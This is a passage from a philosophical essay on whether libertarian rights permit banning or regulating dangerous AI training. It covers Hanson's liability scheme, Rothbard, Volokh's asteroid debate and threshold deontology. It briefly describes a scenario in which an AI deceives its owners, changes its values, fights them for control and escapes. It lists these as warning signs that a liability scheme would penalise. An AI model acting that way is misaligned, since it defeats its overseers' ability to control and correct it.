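Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, would charge companies for harms that have actually happened. Hanson's *Foom Liability* addresses the danger that an AI system will improve itself very quickly, change its values as it does so, and escape its owners' control before they notice. "Foom" is a nickname for this sudden growth. Hanson is less worried about the danger than many people, and wants a policy that would help a great deal if it is real and do little harm if it is not.

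He reasons that for every such disaster there would probably be many near misses, in which a system tried to deceive its owners and failed, say, or escaped but could do only limited damage. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, they would take precautions that also made the disaster less likely. Hanson would hold them strictly liable, as the law does for people who use dynamite or keep tigers, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. The damages would be

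D = (M + H) × F^N,

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owners monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
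- it stole other people's property.

Suppose M is $10 million, F is 2, and a system does $40 million of harm. With three warning signs the owner owes $400 million, and with all eight he owes $12.8 billion. Hanson would also require developers to carry insurance, since these sums could exceed what they own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, said he could see the scheme helping if it were enforced worldwide. A response also titled *Foom Liability* first treats the scheme as a near-total ban on the most advanced AI. It later concludes that the scheme would be better than any likely pause, if the most ambitious companies had to carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

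A catastrophe far short of extinction could exhaust even that much cover. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a company whose system killed a million people would already be bankrupt, so it would have no financial reason to care whether the toll might be higher. Both that article and *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommend punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victims. *Insuring emerging risks* would also require insurance for certain uses of AI.

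Hanson's scheme avoids much of Rothbard's objection, because a company owes nothing until its system has harmed someone. Compulsory insurance does not avoid it, because the government would coerce companies that have not harmed anyone. If liability would make developers careful enough, closing them down by force is unnecessary, so the defence argument does not permit it. But this depends on near misses happening first and on companies learning from them, because nobody could collect damages if the first serious failure killed everyone.

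### People whom the defence argument does not reach

Even if serious risks do cross boundaries, an effective ban would also coerce people who are not imposing any. They still have their rights, and a government would need a catastrophe exception, or their consent, to coerce them in these ways:

- Developers of harmless systems, if the government bans their work because inspectors cannot tell it apart from dangerous work.
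- Chipmakers, power companies and investors who do not know that they are supplying a dangerous project, or whose other sales the ban would restrict.
- Owners of powerful chips who use them for medicine, films or games, if officials register, inspect or confiscate the chips.
- Researchers who publish ideas that others might use to build a dangerous system but who take no part in building one.
- Customers and staff who would be hurt in an attack on a data centre, and people living nearby.
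- Taxpayers who would have to pay for enforcement.

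## Libertarians who refuse any catastrophe exception

A government would need a catastrophe exception to coerce people who threaten nobody, and some libertarians deny that there is one. Rothbard thought that a right stays in force however terrible the results of respecting it. A milder view is that infringing a right is wrong even to prevent a disaster, but that others should excuse the person who does it, or that she should go ahead and accept her punishment. Sasha Volokh, a law professor, caused an uproar in 2011 by doubting that a government may tax people to stop an asteroid. He does allow a government to infringe rights in order to protect rights, but an asteroid does not seem to him to violate any.

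### Rothbard's lifeboat

Rothbard discussed emergencies in a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), which the Mises Institute republished as *Lifeboat Situations*. In his example, a ship is sinking and more than eight people want the eight places in a lifeboat. Critics of absolute rights think such cases show that no right can be inviolable. Rothbard answers that they overlook who owns the boat. If the owner or captain is alive, or left rules for allocating the seats, his decision stands, even if his criteria are bad. If he died without leaving rules, the boat is temporarily unowned, and by the usual libertarian rule for unowned things it belongs to the first eight people to reach it. Passengers may race for the boat but not fight over it, and anyone who throws out one of the first eight violates that person's property rights and may also be guilty of murder.

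Some libertarians, whom Rothbard calls contextualists, think that a drowning man may morally take another person's seat in a lifeboat, and that the property right therefore lapses. Rothbard says this confuses what the man ought to do with whether he commits a crime. Rothbard declines to answer the first question, because a theory of rights is about the proper use of force, not the whole of morality. On the second, he says that taking a seat by force is a crime. The owner may use force to stop the man. Afterwards the owner, or the heir of anyone the man threw out, may prosecute or pardon him.

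So Rothbard does not say that Smith ought to drown. He could allow that a woman who steals a rocket to deflect an asteroid has acted well. But he would let the rocket's owner stop her by force, even if everyone died as a result. This part of his view matters most for a ban on AI training, because it would let a chipmaker that endangered nobody forcibly keep inspectors out of its factory, even if inspecting its chips was the only way to prevent human extinction.

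Rothbard also argues that lifeboat cases cannot test a moral theory, because ethics is for the way people normally live. But if a theory of rights applies only to ordinary life, it cannot support his conclusion that property rights remain absolute in a lifeboat.

### Excuse and punishment

A catastrophe exception would justify an infringement, whereas an excuse leaves the act wrong but reduces or removes the blame because of the circumstances. A libertarian who rejects the exception can still excuse the woman who stole the rocket.

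Rothbard cites an English case from 1884 in which shipwrecked men killed a boy and ate him. The judge, Lord Coleridge, rejected their defence of necessity. He asked who was to judge such a necessity, and how anyone could compare the value of lives. The Crown then reduced the men's death sentences to six months in prison, without changing the rule against killing.

Whether an act is justified or only excused affects what other people may do. The neighbour in Thomson's example may not block a father who is justified in crossing his land. If the father has only an excuse, the neighbour may block the way, and a passer-by who clears it helps the father do wrong. This makes excuses of little use to a government. They suit people who act in terror with no time to think, not a legislature that debates a ban on AI training for months and then writes penalties for breaking it.

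Another problem with accepting punishment is that if the woman should have stolen the rocket, it is hard to see what she would be punished for. She did infringe the owner's right, but paying for the rocket would seem to make up for that. Punishment might deter people from inventing emergencies, though it might also deter the one person who could save everybody. Punishment works even less well for governments, because when a minister orders an infringement, taxpayers usually pay for it, and they may have had no say.

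### The asteroid dispute of 2011

Volokh agreed with a fellow blogger that the United States Constitution allows Congress to spend tax money on protecting the Earth from an asteroid. He was less sure that morality allows it, for reasons he gives in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Asteroid defense and libertarianism*.

1. Taxing people infringes their rights.
2. A government may infringe rights if it thereby protects people's rights to a greater extent, as it does when it pays for police, courts and an army.
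3. An asteroid that hits the Earth does not obviously violate anyone's rights, any more than lightning or a falling tree does.
4. So it is doubtful that a government may tax people to stop one.

The economist Bryan Caplan had once used the asteroid case to argue that Volokh's view must be wrong because it has an absurd consequence. Volokh replied that this argument does not work against someone who is "willing to be absurd". He did allow that if news of the asteroid would set off looting and other crimes, a government could tax people to stop the asteroid and so prevent those crimes. This justification would not apply if the public knew nothing of the danger. He admitted that his conclusion made him uncomfortable and said he was open to persuasion.

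The proviso makes the view look stranger, because whether a government may save humanity would depend on how people would behave in their last weeks. The government would have to let a calm and law-abiding population die, even though it could rescue one that was likely to riot.

TaxProf Blog listed nine posts in the quarrel that followed, four of them by the economist Brad DeLong, who called the first "Empirical Proof that America's Libertarians Are Completely Insane". DeLong thought Volokh was also saying that it would be immoral to warn people about the asteroid, since they might start looting, but Volokh had said nothing against warnings. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2011) in *The Onion meets Poe's Law*, predicted that libertarians would soon deny that asteroids exist. In the comments, Chris Bertram noted that Volokh counted starvation as a natural cause too, so a government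 could act against it only for indirect reasons, such as making law enforcement cheaper. Bertram's remark is more damaging than the jokes, because famines are far more common than asteroid strikes.

The economist Robert Murphy defended Volokh in the Mises Institute's *Empirical Evidence That Brad DeLong Is Completely Obtuse*. He compares taxing people to stop an asteroid with killing someone for organs that would save three others. He thinks both infringe a right merely to prevent deaths from natural causes. Unlike Volokh, he also rejects taxing people to pay for police.

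Murphy then changed the example to one much like Warren's, in which Martians will blow up the Earth unless humans torture 1,000 infants to death. He asked whether DeLong could at least understand someone who thought it would be wrong to comply. Many people could, and some would agree with that person. But the example shows at most that some acts are wrong even when they would save the world. To conclude that taxing a millionaire $100 is one of them, Murphy also needs the premise that a right to money is as strict as a right not to be tortured, which his critics deny.

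### Friedman's cheap theft

David Friedman, an anarchist libertarian who wrote *The Machinery of Freedom*, objects that a small theft could save everyone. Suppose a $100 piece of equipment would deflect the asteroid, but its owner refuses to sell or lend it. A national tax might be wasteful or continue long after the asteroid had passed, but the theft has neither drawback, and the thief could repay the owner the next day. An absolutist still has to say that she may not take the equipment, even though everyone, including the owner, will die if she doesn't.

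According to Murphy's Mises Institute article, Friedman admits that such an act violates a right but hopes people will do it anyway. Rothbard could share that hope, since he takes no position on what the thief should do. But he would have to add that the owner may fight off the thief. It is difficult to hope the theft succeeds while also thinking the owner may prevent it and so let everyone die. Friedman's example therefore counts against Rothbard's version of absolutism as well as the simpler one.

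### Dangers that people make

Volokh's doubt depended on nobody being responsible for an asteroid, whereas AI systems have developers. If reckless developers cross people's boundaries, stopping them protects rights and is more like policing than asteroid defence. Under Volokh's second premise, a government could even tax bystanders to pay for this, or restrict chipmakers that endanger nobody, if rights were better protected as a result. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still support a ban on training dangerous AI systems.

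This depends on what the developers did, since the AI system itself may not be a moral agent. If they took every known precaution and the disaster came from an unforeseeable flaw, their system would kill people much as lightning does, and Volokh's doubt would apply again. Rothbard would go further and say that even careless developers had violated no one's rights, unless the threat was already direct and immediate.

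Many dangers also have both natural and human causes. A drought may become a famine because soldiers steal the grain. On Volokh's view, a government could tax people to stop the theft but might not be allowed to tax them to replace a failed harvest, even though people starve either way. It seems odd that permission to save them should depend on how much of the shortage was somebody's fault.

### Gewirth on a mother's right

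Alan Gewirth, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, defended an absolute right in his 1981 article "Are There Any Absolute Rights?", which Nino reprinted in *Rights*. He was not a libertarian. He thought, for instance, that people have a duty to rescue others when they can do so at no comparable cost. In his example, terrorists threaten to destroy a city with nuclear weapons unless a young lawyer named Abrams publicly tortures his mother to death. They have shown the weapons to a kidnapped scientist and released him to tell the public that the weapons are real. Gewirth says that Abrams must refuse, because his mother has an absolute right not to be tortured to death by her own son.

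Gewirth first reverses the usual argument for exceptions. Critics of absolute rights argue that respecting a right would sometimes lead to disaster, that disaster ought never to happen, and that people therefore ought not to respect the right in such cases. Gewirth replies that if Abrams infringes his mother's right, there will be unspeakable evil, that such evil ought never to happen either, and that Abrams therefore ought to respect her right. Since the two arguments have the same form, Gewirth's reply doesn't defeat the critics' argument, and he still has to explain why the people of the city cannot accuse Abrams of violating their rights by letting them die.

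Gewirth rejects three familiar explanations. The first is that Abrams does not intend the thousands of deaths. Gewirth replies that manufacturers who put carcinogens in food do not intend to kill anyone either, but they are still responsible for the deaths. The second is that Abrams does not kill these people but only lets them die, to which Gewirth answers that someone who will not throw a rope to a drowning man is also to blame. The third is that respect for persons comes before good consequences, and Gewirth asks how Abrams respects the people he leaves to die.

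His own explanation is the "principle of the intervening action". If what A does leads to harm only because B, who knows the circumstances, then intentionally or recklessly causes it, B is responsible for the harm and A is not. Critics blamed Martin Luther King for the riots and deaths that followed his demonstrations, but on this principle the responsibility lay with the opponents whose actions brought them about. Likewise, the terrorists, not Abrams, would violate the rights of the people in the city. Abrams can still try to save them by other means, such as negotiating or helping to search for the bombs. He also has reason to doubt that the terrorists would keep their word if he obeyed. *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), course notes from Pomona College, concludes that Gewirth would still have Abrams refuse if all else failed.

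In other notes from Pomona College, the lecturer objects that the principle applies to every action, whether or not it infringes a right. Suppose the terrorists had asked Abrams only to sing a song in public. If he refused and they destroyed the city, the principle would clear him of all responsibility, which is very hard to believe. Gewirth could restrict it to cases where a right is at stake, but he would have to explain why the terrorists' later choice matters only then. If Abrams should refuse, the reason seems more likely to be the horror of what the terrorists want him to do.

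Even if Gewirth is right about Abrams, he gives libertarians little help. He extends the mother's right to all innocent people, who have a right "not to be made the intended victims of a homicidal project". Taxing people or restricting chip sales is not such a project. When other rights conflict, he ranks them by how necessary they are for human action, so one person's right not to be lied to gives way to another's right not to be killed. The right to Friedman's $100 would presumably give way too. The intervening action principle does not apply to an asteroid, because no other person's action intervenes.

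For Volokh, a developer's recklessness would help to justify infringing other people's rights, since the government would be protecting rights by doing so. On Gewirth's principle, however, the same recklessness would mean that a government that did nothing was not responsible for the deaths. But if officials could have saved everyone by inspecting some chips, the developer's recklessness is a poor reason for not having inspected them.

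### Whether a right must be absolute

Murphy asked whether DeLong thought there was any part of life in which people are absolutely protected from their government, or whether everything comes down to the greatest good. The argument behind his question is that if officials may set a right aside whenever respecting it would have bad enough consequences, its holder seems to have only a permission that lasts until somebody needs what she has.

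This leaves out rights that give way very rarely. A right that yielded only to the survival of humanity would still rule out almost everything that libertarians object to. The word "right" does not ordinarily imply that nothing can override it. *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights*, a law review article, notes that the law and generations of philosophers have recognised that strong enough considerations can override a right. Courts routinely award compensation to owners whose property the state has rightfully taken, much as the father in Thomson's example should pay for the ruined plantings. Gewirth set out to prove that an absolute right exists, but he treated what a right is and whether anything could override it as separate questions. A libertarian may reserve the word "right" for claims that nothing can override, but he then has to show that people have any such rights.

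### Abuse and voluntary alternatives

Lord Coleridge's question about who is to judge the necessity is a better reason for refusing exceptions. Governments often claim an emergency and usually judge the claim themselves. Murphy's example is the war on terror, whose supporters dismissed complaints about torture and imprisonment without trial because lives were at stake. A commenter on John Q's post suggested that libertarians had to oppose asteroid defence because the reasoning that justifies it would also let governments tax people to fight disease, contaminated food and poverty.

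But this is an argument from consequences. It gives people a reason not to trust governments with exceptions, and to demand strong evidence and independent judges if they allow any. It cannot show that infringing a right would be wrong when the emergency is real and nothing else would prevent everyone's death. The worry is also greater for AI than for asteroids. Astronomers in many countries can check an asteroid's path, so a government would find it hard to invent an asteroid threat. Nobody can measure the danger from an AI system so directly, which gives officials more room to exaggerate it. As Quiggin's joke suggests, people who think that no catastrophe could justify coercion also have a motive to disbelieve in any catastrophe that seems to call for it.

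Libertarians often add that coercion would be unnecessary. Murphy imagines a campaign in which each person promises $100 to whichever company stops the asteroid, as judged by a 95 per cent vote of listed astronomers and physicists. If 100 million people signed up, the prize would be $10 billion, and investors would compete to back the most promising plan. The organisers could publish the names of those who pledged and shame the rest. The Mises Institute's *Keep Your Laws Off My Asteroid!* argues that government money would draw scientists to the official plan, leaving nothing else to try if it failed. The article replies to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who counts asteroid defence among the few public goods he wants government to provide. Tabarrok (2015), in *More on Asteroid Defense*, also hoped that private companies mining asteroids might make it easier to deflect one.

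In *libertarian (asteroid) defense*, Sullivan (2011) pointed out a flaw in asteroid insurance to a member of an email list who had proposed it. Insurance against extinction from AI would have the same flaw. Murphy's prize avoids it by paying for success, but he concedes that the prize might not work.

If it did work, the tax would be unnecessary, and a sensible catastrophe exception would not permit it. The disagreement is about what a government may do if the pledges fall short. Barnett recalls that early libertarians treated the good results of respecting rights as a happy coincidence, though they mentioned it in almost every policy discussion. He argues in *Of Chickens and Eggs* that moral rights and the analysis of consequences are compatible. But if the good results are only a coincidence, they may fail to appear in some emergencies, and an absolutist has to defend respecting rights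 even then.

Pledges would also work less well against AI than against an asteroid. Only one company has to deflect the asteroid, but if any of several developers could build a system that kills everyone, all of them have to hold back. Donors could pay each of them to stop, but every payment would give someone else a reason to start an AI company and wait for an offer.

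## Infringing some rights to prevent more violations

Libertarians who find Rothbard too strict can allow exceptions and still care only about rights, by holding that people may infringe rights when this prevents more or worse violations. Volokh's argument for taxing people to pay for police is a mild version of this view. The full version is the utilitarianism of rights that Nozick rejected, with violations weighted by their seriousness.

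Nozick raised the question of infringing some rights to prevent more violations when he discussed an "ultraminimal state", which has a monopoly on enforcing rights but protects only those who pay. A defender of such a state claims to care above all about rights, yet she would leave a poor man unprotected rather than tax his neighbours to protect him. Her position would make little sense if she aimed to minimise violations, but it makes sense if rights limit what she may do, because the poor man's danger then does not permit her to take his neighbours' money.

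Nozick's other example is a mob that will violate many people's rights unless someone calms it by punishing a man she knows to be innocent. A utilitarian of rights would punish him, but Nozick thought she must not. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, Arneson credits Nozick with showing that a moral theory can reject maximization, even of the fulfilment of rights.

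### The paradox of deontology

Nozick saw that this refusal might look irrational. Why would someone who cares so much about a constraint refuse to break it once to stop others from breaking it many times? Cohen, a Marxist critic of Nozick, asked much the same question.

Samuel Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, gave the puzzle its most careful statement. He considers cases where breaking a constraint once would minimize the number of times anyone breaks it and would have no other morally relevant consequences. Applied to A, who can stop W from killing three innocent people only by killing B, his argument runs:

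1. It is morally preferable that nobody kills an innocent person than that anybody does.
2. If a goal is desirable, and one of two acts is certain to achieve it better, then it is rational to choose that act, other things being equal.
3. Fewer innocent people will be killed if A kills B, and nothing else of moral importance depends on A's choice.
4. So it seems rational for A to kill B, and a constraint that forbids it seems irrational.

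Scheffler calls the second premise maximizing rationality. People rely on it constantly, as when they choose a medicine or a route to work, so the argument can appeal even to people who are not consequentialists.

The puzzle can arise without adding up deaths across separate lives. This matters because a follower of Nozick might answer that deaths do not add up in this way, so three killings are not a greater evil than one. In an example from David McNaughton and Piers Rawling's *Deontology*, Bert is about to shoot Anne and several other innocent people, and offers to let the others go if you shoot Anne. She will die whatever you do. Shooting her would leave nobody worse off and save the others, yet an absolute constraint against killing the innocent forbids it.

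Philippa Foot, a British philosopher, attacked the idea that one outcome is better than the other. She thought people can compare outcomes when they are free to act from benevolence, as when rescuers choose between saving a small group and a large one. But when justice forbids an act, she argued, the claim that it would lead to a better state of affairs has no clear meaning. Scheffler replies that people understand such claims perfectly well, and that they face a familiar kind of moral dilemma when they see that they could do more good by violating someone's rights. He also points out that his version of the puzzle compares only numbers of wrongful acts, without calling any state of affairs better.

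Another way out is to deny that there is any shared goal. Perhaps A's moral aim is that A not kill, W's is that W not kill, and the number of killings does not matter morally. Egoism has this structure, and nobody finds it paradoxical that an egoist pursues her own advantage when this leaves others worse off. Scheffler thinks deontologists cannot defend their view this way, because if it did not matter morally whether people killed each other, it would be hard to explain why A should refrain from a killing that would benefit him.

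### Whether wrongness comes from bad outcomes

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mack says he thinks the paradox depends on two consequentialist assumptions. These are that killing is wrong because of its typical results, and that the badness of those results adds up, so that W's three killings are worse than A's one. Nozick rejected both assumptions before he arrived at side constraints. On Nozick's view, A must not kill B because B is an end in himself, and W's plan to kill three other people does not change that.

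Some ordinary duties do work like this. If a woman has promised to drive her friend to the airport, she should not break the promise so that two strangers will keep theirs, because she owes the ride to her friend and was not trying to maximize the number of promises kept. McNaughton and Rawling accept duties of this kind but doubt that they help with killing. The woman has a tie to her friend that she does not have to the strangers, whereas A has no closer tie to B than to W's three victims.

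Mack's reply shows that believing in constraints need not be contradictory, but it is less successful against Scheffler. Scheffler assumes that killings are morally objectionable and that this is at least part of the reason nobody should commit them. He doesn't assume that killing is wrong only because of its results. If there is a further reason why A should not kill B even to prevent three killings, someone has to say what it is.

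Richard Chappell (2005), in *Moral Goals vs. Side-Constraints*, adds an argument from Derek Parfit that moralities of this kind can be self-defeating. Suppose two factory owners each leak poison onto five neighbours' land, and each has equipment that could stop either one of his own leaks or three of the other man's. Each will still poison four neighbours' land if both men stop their own leaks, but only two if they stop each other's. Both therefore commit more violations when each tries only to reduce his own.

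Chappell anticipates the reply that a side constraint is not an aim, though he finds it odd to say that people have no moral aims. The reply seems good enough here. Nozick's constraint forbids the factory owners to poison anyone, rather than requiring them to leak as little as they can, and each could comply by closing his factory. Parfit's argument is a stronger objection to duties such as caring for one's own children, which parents cannot fulfil by doing nothing.

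### Kamm on inviolability

Frances Kamm, Warren Quinn and Thomas Nagel have tried to supply the missing reason. They propose that a person's moral status depends on what others may do to him, not on what they actually do. If W kills X, X was still someone whom nobody was permitted to kill. But if A may kill B to prevent three killings, then nobody is inviolable, including the three people A saves, since others may kill them whenever doing so would prevent more killings. If killing to minimize killings were permissible, more people would survive, but everyone would have a lower moral status.

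This explains why someone who values inviolability would not minimize killings. McNaughton and Rawling object that it does not show people are inviolable, just as the fact that it might be better if everyone lived longer does not show that they do. Nagel saw the problem and suggested that inferring that something is true because it would be better if it were may be acceptable in ethics, where the conclusion is moral rather than factual. McNaughton and Rawling think he is lowering the standard of proof to rescue the constraint.

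Their other question is harder to answer. Kamm's defenders say that persons deserve special respect, but why should that respect forbid A to harm B, instead of requiring him to minimize harm to persons? Persons could instead have the status of being so important that others must do whatever it takes to save them. The three people W is about to kill would have this status if everyone were required to minimize harm, but they lack it on Kamm's view. Her defenders need a reason to think that inviolability, which protects a person from being sacrificed, matters more than a guarantee of rescue.

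Inviolability can also come in degrees. If it is wrong to kill a person to save five people, or five thousand, but permissible to kill them to save everyone alive, that person still has a very high status. So even if Kamm's argument succeeds, it gives little support to a constraint with no exceptions.

### From prerogatives to restrictions

Scheffler accepts a prerogative, which lets each person give her own projects more weight than an impartial observer would, so she need not always do what is best overall. A violinist, for example, may spend the evening practising even if she could do more good by raising money for famine relief. But Scheffler finds no good argument for restrictions that forbid people to do what is best. He therefore sees no convincing reason to forbid others from sacrificing the violinist when that would be best overall, even though she may refuse to sacrifice herself.

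In *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights*, Mack (2005) argues that this position is unstable, because whatever justifies the prerogative also justifies restrictions. If the violinist may live her own life, others must not suppress her choice for the sake of the overall good. Otherwise she could decline to spend her evening raising money, but a stranger could lock away her violin until she did. Mack is trying to close the gap in Nozick's argument from the separateness of persons, which seemed to show that the passer-by may refuse to give blood, but not that the doctors must not take it.

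McNaughton and Rawling consider a similar case. A man wants to buy a house, although he could do more good by choosing a cheaper one and giving the difference to Oxfam. A stranger agrees that the man has no duty to do this, but tries to wreck the purchase anyway. McNaughton and Rawling admit that the man needs some protection, but they would provide it by treating non-interference as valuable. The stranger would then have a strong reason to leave him alone, though greater values could outweigh it.

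Their answer exposes a weakness in Mack's argument. He shows that prerogatives need protecting, but a minimizer can also protect them, by trying to keep the number of people interfered with as low as possible. Suppose W is about to lock up three violinists, and A can stop him only by locking up a fourth. The reason for letting people live their own lives applies equally to all four. To forbid A from acting, Mack must again explain why A should respect the fourth violinist's prerogative when that means letting W lock up the other three.

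Shelly Kagan, a consequentialist, gives a different reason to think that prerogatives need restrictions. He asks why a man who may let a stranger die to avoid losing $10,000 may not also kill a stranger to gain $10,000. McNaughton and Rawling answer that killing for personal gain can be wrong without a constraint like Nozick's, because it does no good that could justify it. They also think that killing may be worse than failing to save, and that a potential rescuer usually shares responsibility with others who could have helped. So Kagan's example supports a ban on selfish killing, which a minimizer would accept too, but not a ban on killing one person to prevent three killings.

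McNaughton and Rawling tentatively conclude that there are no constraints, only special obligations and permissions to favour one's own concerns. They think this would change little in practice. Taking $10 from one person to give another $20, for example, would usually still be wrong, because losing money one came by honestly may be worse than not receiving a windfall. But they allow that breaking a serious constraint could do more good than harm in dire circumstances, so a libertarian who wanted to refuse a catastrophe exception could not rely on their view.

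### Carlsmith on what victims care about

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that these distinctions do not seem to matter to the people whom constraints protect. He starts with the difference between killing someone and letting him die. Maria is driving along a road towards Wilfred, and only one of them can live. Many people think she may save herself if rescuing him would require giving up her life, but must let herself die if she could survive only by running him over. Suppose that from a distance Maria can't tell which situation she is in. Her life depends on the answer, but Wilfred may not care about it at all. He does not want to die, but he would give up nothing to be left to die rather than killed, or the reverse.

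Carlsmith asks to whom the difference between killing and letting die is so important, if not to Wilfred. It can hardly be Maria, since she may die because of it. One could say that Wilfred has reason to care whether Maria wrongs him, but this is circular, because the difference was supposed to explain why killing is a wrong and letting die is not.

He thinks the paradox of deontology has a similar source. Constraints ought to protect something that the potential victims of a violation have reason to care about. But W's three victims have the same interests as B, so it is unclear why their interests do not outweigh his.

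A libertarian can reply that people care about who controls their lives as well as how well those lives go. A woman may mind a thief taking $100 from her more than losing it in the street, and a patient who would gladly donate a kidney may be horrified if surgeons take it while she sleeps. This seems a fair answer about killing and letting die, at least for some victims, but it does not solve the paradox. W takes control away from three people while A would take it from one, and if control is what matters, the three have as much reason to want it as B does.

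Carlsmith argues against the belief that these distinctions matter in themselves. He leaves room for practical defences, such as the claim that people live together better if they follow simple rules against harming each other. A libertarian could adopt such a defence, but he would have to give up absolute rights, because, as McNaughton and Rawling note, rules chosen for their good results would allow people to break them when catastrophe threatens.

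None of these replies gives a fully satisfying account of why A must not kill B, but that does not make minimizing violations right. Many people are more confident that the innocent man should not suffer to appease the mob than they are of any premise in Scheffler's argument. Scheffler himself says that maximizing may not be the whole of rationality, but he adds that appealing to intuition does not resolve the conflict, since maximizing is intuitive too.

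### Ten owners of chips

Suppose a criminal group has built an AI system that will kill 5,000 people by disabling hospital equipment. To do this, the system must hijack a set of chips, and only ten people own a set that is powerful enough. All ten bought their chips lawfully, guard them carefully and use them to design drugs or make films. Police cannot defend the victims by stopping the criminals, because they cannot find them. They also do not know whose chips the system will hijack, so to prevent the attack they would have to confiscate all ten sets. The owners refuse to hand them over.

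Someone who wants to minimize violations would take the chips, because that would infringe ten property rights to prevent 5,000 killings. She would refuse only if she thought a confiscation was more than 500 times as bad as a killing. Nozick's constraint forbids taking the chips, because the owners have threatened nobody and each has the right to decide what happens to his chips. The danger to the patients is a reason for the police to ask for the chips, but it doesn't permit confiscation.

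Like Volokh's, her permission depends on the deaths being rights violations. If nobody was to blame for them, she would have to leave the chips alone. She could avoid this by also counting deaths that violate no one's rights, but then she would no longer be minimizing only violations.

Making the disaster bigger does not answer Nozick, because it would show only that constraints are not absolute, not that rights are goals. It does seem absurd to leave the chips with their owners if the system would kill all 8 billion people alive, and Chappell similarly says it is "quite clear" that we should sacrifice one person to save the universe. A reader who answered him agreed that one ought to make the sacrifice, but thought it would still wrong the victim, however much was at stake.

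The paradox arises whenever breaking a constraint once would prevent two similar acts, so it doesn't depend on large numbers. If Scheffler's argument is sound, it justifies even small sacrifices for slightly larger gains. A successful reply to it may work just as well when 8 billion lives are at stake. The size of a catastrophe can make an exception hard to resist, but it cannot explain why a constraint should hold in smaller cases.

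### Minimizing and thresholds

Someone who thinks that constraints give way only above a threshold would agree with the minimizer about human extinction but disagree with her about nearly everything else. Suppose thieves are about to steal chips from eleven owners, and police can prevent this only by permanently confiscating equally valuable chips from ten others. A minimizer would confiscate them, because ten losses are fewer than eleven. A believer in thresholds would let the thefts happen, because a net saving of one person's chips is far too small to count as preventing a catastrophe.

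The difference would be much greater for a permanent system of regulation. Suppose inspectors could prevent 1,100 break-ins by industrial spies each year by searching 1,000 laboratories without grounds for suspicion, and that the searches were as intrusive as the break-ins. On the minimizing view, preventing a net 100 intrusions would justify the searches every year, and officials could defend almost any new power by forecasting a similar gain. The threshold view would rule out the searches, so officials could prevent break-ins only by means that infringe nobody's rights, such as helping laboratories buy better locks.

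Someone who believes in thresholds therefore also has to answer the paradox. She needs a reason why police may not take chips from ten people to protect eleven, and that reason must stop being decisive when enough lives are at stake.

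## Threshold deontology

Threshold deontology is the view that people may infringe a moral constraint only to prevent harm above some threshold. On this view, it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save two others, but it may be permissible to kill one to save a million.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore called himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture. His main critic is Larry Alexander, also a legal philosopher. According to Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore holds that one may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that torture becomes permissible, and perhaps mandatory, when enough lives are at stake. Moore and Alexander later co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), which lists six ways for a deontologist to respond to moral catastrophes. They find only two very plausible,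 absolutism and a threshold.

### Fixed thresholds, rising thresholds and ratios

Let H be the harm that someone would avert by infringing a right, and T the threshold. She may infringe the right only if

H ≥ T,

and only if nothing less drastic would avert the harm. The simplest version fixes T at the same level for every constraint. Another lets T rise with the gravity of the infringement, so that it takes more to justify stepping on a baby than stepping on a snail. One can also require a ratio between the harm averted and the harm done. If h is the harm to the person whose right gives way and k is the required ratio, the condition is

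H ≥ k × h.

A ratio is therefore a rising threshold that rises in strict proportion to the harm done.

Suppose poisonous gas is drifting from a factory towards a town, and a guard can stop it only by sealing a tunnel, which will suffocate a worker inside. Let T be 1,000 lives for killing one person, and let k be 1,000. Under all three versions, the guard must then leave the tunnel open if the gas would kill 999 people, but may seal it if the gas would kill 1,000 or 1,001.

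The versions give different answers if there are two workers in the tunnel, or if the guard can block the gas by ruining a neighbour's $20,000 van. The table assumes that the rising threshold is 1,500 lives for killing two people and one life for ruining a van. It also assumes that a life is worth $10 million, so under the ratio version the guard may ruin the van only if doing so averts at least $20 million of harm, the equivalent of two deaths.

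| What the guard must do | Fixed threshold | Rising threshold | Ratio of 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one worker | 1,000 lives: forbidden at 999, permitted at 1,000 and 1,001 | 1,000 lives: forbidden at 999, permitted at 1,000 and 1,001 | 1,000 lives: forbidden at 999, permitted at 1,000 and 1,001 |
| Kill two workers | 1,000 lives: forbidden at 999, permitted at 1,000 and 1,001 | 1,500 lives: forbidden in all three cases | 2,000 lives: forbidden in all three cases |
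| Ruin a van | 1,000 lives: forbidden at 999, permitted at 1,000 and 1,001 | 1 life: permitted in all three cases | 2 lives: permitted in all three cases |

The fixed threshold gives the worst results. It forbids the guard to ruin a van even to save 999 people. It also doesn't specify how much he may do once the threshold is met. If ordinary consequentialism takes over at that point, he may suffocate 500 workers to save 1,000 townspeople. Moore and Alexander note that it is uncertain how people should reason above the threshold, and that one option is to keep giving extra weight to the harm an agent does herself. A ratio does this automatically, but a ratio of 1,000 to 1 has the disturbing implication that saving all 8 billion people alive would justify killing up to 8 million.

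Most defenders of thresholds prefer one that rises with the seriousness of the act. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, quotes the philosopher Samantha Brennan, who thinks much less must be at stake to justify punching someone in the nose than to justify killing him. For murder, Thomas Nagel suggested a threshold of about fifty innocent lives, which Cook reads as a ratio of roughly 50 to 1.

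### Which gains count

A threshold theory also needs a rule for what may count towards the total. Brennan requires each beneficiary to have some minimum at stake, so that no number of minor headaches could help to justify a murder. At least one beneficiary must also stand to lose as much as the person whose right is overridden. Thomson, who gave the example of the father driving across a neighbour's land, also developed an account of thresholds in *The Realm of Rights*. Cook groups her with Brennan as having firm commitments about which gains can override a right.

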